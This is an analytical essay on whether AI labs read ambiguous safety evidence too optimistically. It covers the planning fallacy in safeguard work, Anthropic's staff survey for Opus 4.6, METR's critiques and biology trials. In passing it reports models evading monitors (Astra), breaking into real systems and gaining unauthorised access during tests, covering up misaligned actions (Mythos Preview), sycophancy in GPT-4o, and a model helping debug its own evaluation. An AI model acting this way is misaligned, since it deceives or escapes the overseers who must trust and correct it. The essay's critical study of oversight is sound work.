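Great ability in medicine implies dangerous ability in biology, so someone who expects the first should be less reassured by a negative test result than a sceptic. The test described earlier misses 20% of dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones. If she began with a 30% chance that the model was dangerous, a negative result should lower her estimate to about 9%. A colleague who thinks AI is mostly hype, and who began at 5%, can lower his to about 1%. After the same result, the believer in AI's powers should think danger more than seven times as likely as the sceptic does.

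The affect heuristic predicts the opposite, because a person who admires the model will tend to see less danger in it. The survey by Brauner and colleagues provides weak evidence about which tendency is stronger. Experts who thought the listed developments more likely also rated them as more useful, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation between likelihood and risk was only 0.14, and with so few experts it could easily be zero. But the list mixed abilities with consequences such as loneliness and lost jobs, so the likelihood ratings don't measure only belief in what AI can do. Someone may also expect the models of 2030 to do remarkable things and, without contradiction, think that this year's model cannot yet help anyone make a virus.

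Hope for safety does make people easier to reassure, but at a different point, when they judge the safeguards. Someone who trusts developers to control their models can accept every alarming result about what a model can do and still assume that the safeguards will hold. Sometimes that will be correct, since safeguards do improve and a lab's past success with them is evidence. It becomes a bias when the person demands less proof that the safeguards work because she already believes they will.

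Strong believers in AI may therefore be quite willing to announce that a model is dangerously capable, which also implies that it is impressive. If their hopes bias them, the bias is more likely to affect how they read tests of safeguards, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's decision on Astra fits this pattern. The company conceded that the model had the dangerous ability and relied on safeguards, although the model sometimes evaded the company's monitors. That judgement may have been right, but it depended on how much evasion the company considered manageable.

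## Do labs underestimate how long safety work will take?

A lab can also trust safeguards it has not built yet. It may release a model with an unfinished monitoring system because it expects to finish the system within weeks, or accept an ambiguous result because it expects to have a better test soon. This is reasonable only if the lab can predict when its safety work will be done. People are often bad at predicting when their own projects will be finished, but it is hard to show that AI labs have made the same mistake.

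### Why plans run late

People who plan a project tend to underestimate how long it will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. They thought wishful thinking sometimes caused it, but noted that it often occurred even when people were penalized for underestimating.

Their explanation was that planners rely on the wrong evidence. Planners work through the steps of the project and estimate how long they should take, which psychologists now call the inside view, instead of asking how long similar projects took, which is the outside view. The inside view tends to give a date that is too early, because a plan can go wrong in many ways that each seem unlikely. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. If ten independent problems each have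 a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%. Planners who add extra time usually add too little, because they stay close to their original date.

Kahneman and Tversky thought people were especially likely to neglect the record of similar projects when they were deeply involved in their own and it seemed unique. Both conditions probably apply to a team building safeguards for a new kind of model. Some predictions also have hardly any record to draw on. One of Kahneman and Tversky's examples was when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia, and controlling superhuman AI is at least as new a problem.

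Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 Canadian psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for a best guess of when they would submit, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
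| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later. Their best guesses were about three weeks too short, and half missed even their worst-case dates. Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77). Similarly, a lab could correctly predict which safeguard will be ready first and still expect all of them too early.

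In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems. Most could remember being late before, but they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that assignment. Reminding students of their record did not help. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared only when they also had to describe how this assignment could end up taking as long as their earlier ones. Even then, their individual predictions were no more accurate, because some were now too late instead of too early. Other students who predicted when these students would finish overestimated how long they would take.

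*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reviewed the research and found no general tendency to underestimate how long work takes, the error known as the planning fallacy. People often predicted small tasks correctly or allowed too much time for them, but software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%. This may be partly because people are more likely to start a project if they have underestimated the work. Building safeguards for a frontier model is more like a large software project than a small task, so a modest overrun would be normal even at a lab with no particular bias.

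### How a wrong date could affect a release

Belief in AI's benefits could make the overrun larger, because people who want to finish quickly tend to predict that they will. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which some participants could earn money by being among the fastest at folding paper. Those participants predicted shorter times than the others but took about as long. The evidence is mixed, though. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995) describes two experiments that offered people a prize for solving anagrams quickly. In one of them, people offered the prize predicted shorter times and also finished faster.

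Someone who thinks AI will soon cure diseases has a strong reason to want the safety work finished. An optimistic personality seems to matter much less, since Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that it has little or no connection with underestimating how long tasks take. Nobody appears to have compared the forecasts of lab staff who are more and less hopeful about AI.

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each month until a certain safeguard is in place, and the lab accepts a total risk of up to 0.5% over that period. The lab expects to finish the safeguard in two months, which implies a risk of 0.4%, so it releases the model. If the work takes four months, the risk is 0.8%, which exceeds the lab's limit even though the testers read every result correctly.

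Misjudging when the safeguard will be ready would matter less if the lab compared releasing now with waiting for the safeguard. If the safeguard takes twice as long, people are exposed to the danger for twice as long, but they would also lose twice the benefits by waiting, so the better choice stays the same. A strict rule against releasing the model before the safeguard is ready would also prevent a mistaken release, because the model would come out late instead.

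But a lab with such a rule may still start the work too late. If it begins a four-month job two months before the planned launch, it will reach the launch date with the work half done. It must then postpone the launch, break the rule or settle for a weaker safeguard, while staff and customers are expecting the model.

Labs sometimes choose to wait. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release of a newer version of Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its tasks and permissions. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training a month earlier, and that Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

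### Superalignment's four years

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to that point. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

The four-year goal looks like an extreme case of the inside view. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said in 2023 that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people and didn't think anyone else did. He thought the team could start with the much easier problem of aligning the next generation of models. That may have been a sensible plan, but nobody had done similar work from which to judge whether four years was enough.

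However, the forecast was never tested, because OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, more than three years before the four-year period was due to end in July 2027. The available evidence suggests that the team lacked resources. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power and worked with far less from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said that OpenAI had never made clear whether the promised 20% meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for the first three years with most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little by the time it was dissolved without yet breaking its promise.

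Leike's complaint that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety suggests that the company's priorities also changed, or that safety never ranked as high as the announcement implied. He was hardly neutral, but his account agrees with what Fortune's sources said about computing power.

The lack of resources does not fully excuse the original plan. Someone taking the outside view in 2023 could have asked how often companies give a research team everything they promised when their product teams want the same chips. A schedule that depends on full funding has the same weakness as a building schedule that depends on there being no strikes. If OpenAI's planners made this mistake, they misjudged their own company, but we can't infer from that whether they also underestimated the research.

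Such plans also depend on the team staying together. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's undefined safety levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The company committed to defining ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3.

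Anthropic had done part of this work by the time it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That March, it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons such as biological ones, split its threshold for AI research into two levels, and said more about the safeguards each would require. But in February 2026, Anthropic still described its higher ASLs as "largely undefined". It rewrote the policy instead of completing them, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

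Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped they would by the time models became this capable. Both errors were optimistic, but neither was about how long the company's own work would take, so they are not clear examples of the planning fallacy.

More time might not have helped with the hardest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It could also have kept a demanding definition and stopped building more capable models until it could comply. Few companies would do that while their rivals carried on, so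 competition probably explains part of the change.

A smaller commitment offers better evidence of a wrong forecast. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests with a safety margin, so that they would give warning before a model trained with up to six times as much effective computing power became dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it conceded that its techniques still could not predict this with confidence.

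The same review found that Anthropic had missed its three-month deadline for the latest round of tests by three days. The delay was small, and Anthropic says its teams used the time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months so they would not have to rush. This may well have made each round better, but it also let a model improve for twice as long before anyone had to test it again.

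In May 2025, the month it first needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that those safeguards had to stop. The revised policy, which Anthropic called a minor change, excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign state. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were the most sophisticated of the state-backed ones. Anthropic might have made the change because it had run out of time, or because it had studied the threat more closely and decided that the old standard was unrealistic. Outsiders would need to see its internal schedule to know which.

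Other work has gone to plan. Anthropic published a list of safety goals in February 2026 and met two of them within six weeks. It launched some ambitious research projects on security and wrote an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. It is easier to predict when a project will start than when it will succeed, so meeting these goals is weak evidence that the company can forecast when a new safeguard will work.

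### Days where testers once had weeks

In July 2026, several people who test AI models before release told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The article gives no figures for how common this is, and testers have an interest in asking for more time and better access. Their complaint is still plausible, because several things that would shorten tests were happening at once.

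The labs were racing to release new models. Tests also needed more computing power, and outside researchers often shared a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blamed the voluntary nature of outside testing. He said testers depend on the companies for access and so "have to stay on their good side". This makes it hard for them to insist on more time.

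Money also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten flaws could cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it.

These causes all involve competition, resources or bargaining power. But the planning fallacy could also shorten tests, even if nobody misjudged how long testing takes, because testing before release comes near the end of a project. Suppose a lab with a fixed launch date allows nine weeks to finish a model and three weeks to test it. If finishing the model takes 20% longer than planned, the overrun for the median large software project, it uses up almost 13 of the 21 days set aside for testing and leaves about eight. Labs would have to publish their planned and actual schedules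 before anyone could tell how often this happens.

### Dates that were never predictions

A lab may also set a date that it doesn't expect to meet. In one experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students with a deadline for an assignment predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days on average. They took 11.0 days, finishing shortly before the average deadline of 12.9 days. Their finishing times depended strongly on the deadline and much less on their predictions. A manager who wants a safeguard soon therefore has a good reason to set an early deadline, even if she doesn't expect her team to meet it.

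Anthropic says it uses goals in this way. It describes its current safety goals as ambitious but achievable, and hopes they will force the company to make progress. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has promised to grade its progress in public. OpenAI's four-year target for Superalignment may have served a similar purpose. If so, missing it would show only that the target was ambitious.

An ambitious target becomes dangerous when someone else treats it as a forecast. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's summary of what software developers meant by their time estimates, 37% had assumed that nothing would go wrong, 27% had given the most likely time, and 22% didn't know what they had meant. If a safety team says "two months" to motivate itself and a release committee takes this as the expected time, the lab may release a model too early even though neither group was overconfident.

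People who forecast AI progress have often made the opposite mistake and expected it to take too long. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by a date 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. More recently, OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated its own model before the Hugging Face breach. Researchers who were simply too optimistic about how quickly technology arrives would not have made these errors.

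For safety work, however, the two errors add up. Suppose a lab expects to have a dangerous model in 12 months and the safeguards for it in nine, which leaves three months to spare. If the model is ready after eight months and the safeguards take 20% longer than expected, the lab will have a dangerous model without safeguards for almost three months.

AI could also make safety work faster than past projects suggest. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. If agents take over much of the engineering of safeguards, the usual overruns may shrink. Agents will help less with studies that depend on people or laboratory work, like the wet-lab trial whose results came too late for Anthropic's newer models. The same agents help build more capable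 models, so the danger could arrive sooner too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on the day of the company's announcement that no lab should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed.

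## How have labs read ambiguous results?

Labs publish many of their decisions about finished models, often with some of the evidence. The most detailed public account of an ambiguous result is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could do a junior researcher's job, and relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

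### Sixteen employees and one threshold

At the time, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic treats this ability as an early warning, because AI that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that the company's ways of assessing risk stop working. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic required strong security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level.

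Anthropic had meant to use automated tests to rule out the ability. It set a threshold for each test, and a model that scored below it would probably lack the ability. Opus 4.6 reached most of these thresholds.

| Task | Anthropic's level | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level machine-learning code | 100 times | 190 times (427 with experimental tools) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
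| Help a weaker model do better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

These scores could no longer rule out the ability, but they didn't show that the model had it. Even the hardest task would take an expert only about 40 hours, and the goal is clear from the start, while a researcher also has to choose between problems and work for weeks on a task that nobody has fully defined. The model was in what Anthropic would soon call a "zone of ambiguity".

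Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher in their own area of work after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Several of those last five had given inconsistent answers. For instance, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but doubt that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. According to the system card, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

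Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many worried answers would prevent a rule-out. It wrote only that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many affirmative answers, across most or all areas of its research. Five of the 16 answers (31%) were worried, a result that a reasonable person could interpret either way until the follow-up removed the ambiguity.

Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed, deliberately including people from general research and infrastructure, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. It reasoned, sensibly, that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well. The median respondent estimated that the model raised their productivity by 100%, less than heavy users had estimated before.

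Some of the other evidence was more persuasive than the vote. Staff wrote that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic's records of everyday use showed it failing at many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. But experimental tools more than doubled its best result in one test, so better tools might reveal abilities that the standard tests had missed. According to the system card, some of the 16 respondents felt the model would already be close to the threshold if it had powerful enough tools, which a reader could not tell from "0 of 16".

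Anthropic's staff were also under time pressure, and they used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the tests and analyse the results. Anthropic conceded that this could let a model with harmful goals influence its own assessment. It did not think the risk was significant, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But that reasoning is partly circular if it relies on any tests the model had helped to debug.

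Anthropic disclosed its doubts. It published the first set of answers alongside the final one, described the case for a rule-out as "more tenuous than for any previous model", and placed the model in a "gray zone". It also wrote the report that crossing the threshold would have required, about the danger that a model might secretly sabotage the work people give it, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed that report too, with access to five passages that the public version omitted.

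Anthropic could therefore have admitted that the model might be over the threshold and still released it, since it already had the security and was writing the report. This makes it less likely that eagerness to release the model decided how the company read the 16 answers. It also means nobody knows how the company would have read them if the release had depended on it.

### METR's objections to the survey

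Anthropic used the survey again in its February risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, is the most thorough criticism of the survey. METR saw the questions and exchanged messages with Anthropic about the answers.

METR objected that Anthropic had gone back only to the people with worrying answers. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Even without that pressure, checking only the worrying answers misses people who gave a reassuring answer by mistake. Suppose that of 16 people, four think replacement is likely and 12 think it unlikely, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then give worrying answers, three of them by mistake. A company that contacts those six will correct the three mistakes and report three worried people,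 missing the fourth, who ticked "unlikely" by accident. If it contacted all 16, it would get the correct count of four.

Ditto and Lopez found a similar habit in people who rechecked a medical test only when the result was bad. Anthropic, though, had a legitimate reason to ask about the answers, because they were inconsistent, and METR rated the problem as minor. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that anyone had been strongly pressured.

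A more serious problem was that the most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, though hardly anyone would say a 40% chance rules something out. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level out or in, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

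One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among the 16 who did not think the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate report would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared an updated review that accounted for the correction.

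METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, so errors in a staff survey need not favour the company.

The threshold may have been too narrow. AI could do all the programming, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. AI would not have fully replaced any researcher, but progress could become dramatically faster, which is the danger the threshold is supposed to warn of.

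Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR relied on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

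Much of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision in February. The company seems to have reached the right conclusion before it had strong enough evidence for it. That did no harm with Opus 4.6, but a dangerous model would have done its damage during the months of public use that reassured METR.

### The same decision about stronger models

Anthropic later made the same decision about more capable models. By August 2026 it had revised the threshold, which would now be met if AI research moved at twice the pace it would without AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products. The company thought its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer showed any improvement between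 models. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the threshold, but with less confidence than in its earlier reports, according to an article on the trading platform Webull.

METR reviewed this decision with far more access to Anthropic's internal data, and its conclusion was less reassuring than in May. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

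According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations despite its greater access, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

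Deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold may give little warning before later models do. In February Anthropic expected, "with high probability", that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Within six months it had models that an outside reviewer thought might have crossed it, though Anthropic's official position was still that they had not. This does not show that the February decision was wrong, since it concerned a weaker model and a different threshold.

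### Mixed results in biology

Anthropic also had to test Opus 4.6 against a biology threshold it had added in 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. The automated tests and the trials with people gave conflicting results.

Outside experts helped set a lower limit for concern on six short computational tasks about analysing and engineering pathogens. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to exceed it on all six. The model also outperformed human experts on a set of general computational biology problems. By these measures, Anthropic could not rule out the danger.

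In the most relevant trial, PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Fewer failures meant the model was more useful and therefore more dangerous. Anthropic would have been concerned if participants working with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but those working with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

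| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Anthropic summarized Opus 4.6 as slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but the experts had one day less with it. The results in the table improve with every extra day, so they are consistent with the three models being equally helpful. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gap. Between the two-day and the four-day trials, the average fell by 1.4 failures a day. At that rate, a fourth day would have brought the Opus 4.6 average down to about 5.2 failures. That is still far above 1.8, so the shorter trial invalidates the comparison between models but not the rule-out.

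The limit of 1.8 was new. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal. It lowered the limit after further analysis and expert advice, because it thought the new level better represented the problems people would face carrying out a complex protocol in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which was above both limits, but it could matter for a later model. An average of three failures, for example, would have caused concern under the old limit but not the new one. Anthropic loosened the limit after users of Opus 4.5 had come within 1.1 failures of the old one. It may have been right about the laboratory, but outsiders can't check the advice it received.

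Other trials had mixed results. In one, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan a novel biological procedure. Those with a Claude model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. More than a dozen experts who probed the model for dangerous knowledge found that it sped up their research but invented references and could not reliably distinguish good ideas from bad ones.

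Anthropic gave more weight to the trials with people than to the computational tasks, and ruled out the danger. That was reasonable, because writing a protocol for a virus is much closer to making a weapon than analysing a genome. The company still said it had ruled the danger out less clearly than it would like. It had a limited understanding of who might misuse the model and what they would need, partly because it could not access restricted information.

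By August, Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that the models did not meet the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it did more than any test result to settle whether the models met the threshold.

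### When reassurance turned out to be wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests had looked good and users in a limited trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The company withdrew the update within days, admitted that releasing it had been a mistake, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the measurements looked good.

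OpenAI trusted its measurements of GPT-4o over the impressions of a few experts, while Anthropic trusted 16 employees' impressions of Opus 4.6 over its measurements, most of which the model had passed. Each choice is defensible, but both companies gave more weight to the evidence that favoured release. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they involve different kinds of problem, flattery for GPT-4o and automated research for Opus 4.6. The simplest explanation for OpenAI's mistake is an ordinary commercial one, that users liked the product.

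In 2026, Anthropic gave a reassuring account of incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. In a letter to the American Congress, Anthropic blamed the set-up and said that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later withdrew this account, and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better.

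The set-up explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they continued if there were signs that the systems were real. A company that hopes its models are well behaved will find the technical explanation attractive because it is true, though incomplete, and suggests an easy fix.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. The model's system card came out the next month, before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. It described the model as well aligned, though sometimes too ready to take risky actions without permission. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident because it did not cover all the tests that had internet access. Staff found the gap in August while collecting transcripts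 for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### What caution has cost

Labs have also acted on doubts that they could have explained away. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. The system card for Opus 4.6 cites that decision as the precedent for writing the extra report on sabotage. In both cases Anthropic took the precaution without settling the factual question, so a biased reading of the evidence would matter much less.

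The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 had a large gap from the beginning. Anthropic relies on programs called classifiers to block dangerous biological requests, but The Next Web reports that until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages with the models over 11 months. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records of suspicious messages, so the lack of alarms during that time does not show that nobody made dangerous requests.

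When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model search every message from the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people it had asked to try to misuse the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic then corrected its February risk report, which had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" without considering these platforms. It now thinks the rating should have been "low". The original rating was too reassuring because Anthropic had overlooked the platforms, not because it had misread ambiguous evidence. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed other, similar problems.

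Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models also rose in small steps. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. The model had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of it had covered up what they did, but Anthropic did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm. In August it raised the rating to "low".

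The August change is close to the opposite of a reassuring reading. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff argued on both sides. The company chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was admirable, but it required little sacrifice, since the new rating did not stop Anthropic from using or selling any model. A "very low" rating would also have been awkward to defend after widely reported break-ins.

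*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of the new rating in October. The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing.

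A rating that rests on what models can't yet do will go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. But the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

Anthropic took a more expensive precaution with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it released the model only to selected organisations, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As of February, Anthropic's policy had no formal capability threshold for cybersecurity, so no such threshold required the restriction. Amodei later listed the delay, along with the company's biology safeguards, among the steps that had cost Anthropic the most commercially. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but thinks that in several of Amodei's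 examples other legitimate considerations left the company little choice.

The limited release did not fully prevent unauthorized use. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models they weren't authorized to use. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes, and fixed the flaw the same day. No one took the model itself or any customer data.

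In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra that "didn't quite meet the bar". This is probably the best evidence that labs don't always resolve doubts in their own favour. OpenAI's wording suggests that the model came close, and a team looking for reasons to release it could surely have found some. But the circumstances were unusual. The breach of Hugging Face was recent, and OpenAI's chief executive had just joined the calls for the industry to slow down. OpenAI had also released the previous version of Astra only weeks before, so its customers already had a very capable model.

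### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Outsiders know about most of these decisions from the labs' own documents. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety practices, criticised the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He pointed out that models often did very well on tests of dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and that the companies usually didn't explain why these results indicated safety. He also thought that the companies failed to draw out everything their models could do, and published too little for anyone else to tell how much they had missed.

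The system card for Opus 4.6 is a good test of this criticism because it is so detailed. It gives limits for most of its tests, reports when the model exceeded them and explains why Anthropic went ahead. Even so, METR concluded that the evidence in the risk report based on it was inadequate, so Stein-Perlman's complaint applies even to one of the better reports. METR still thought the risk report's conclusion was correct.

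Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She also argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If nobody agrees on how to read the evidence, it is hard to say that a lab has misread it. This ambiguity protects labs from criticism and makes some of the criticism unfair.

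Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the section on misalignment in the company's August report. According to The Next Web, the 24-minute review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed and that some tests had leaked into the training data. It also criticized Anthropic's removal of a highly informative incident from the public version.

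Anthropic called these criticisms fair. It said it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report without doing so. A review by a company's own model is weak evidence, because the model may be biased for or against its developer. But Anthropic accepted the findings, so on this point it agrees that its report was somewhat too reassuring.

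### Comparing the cases

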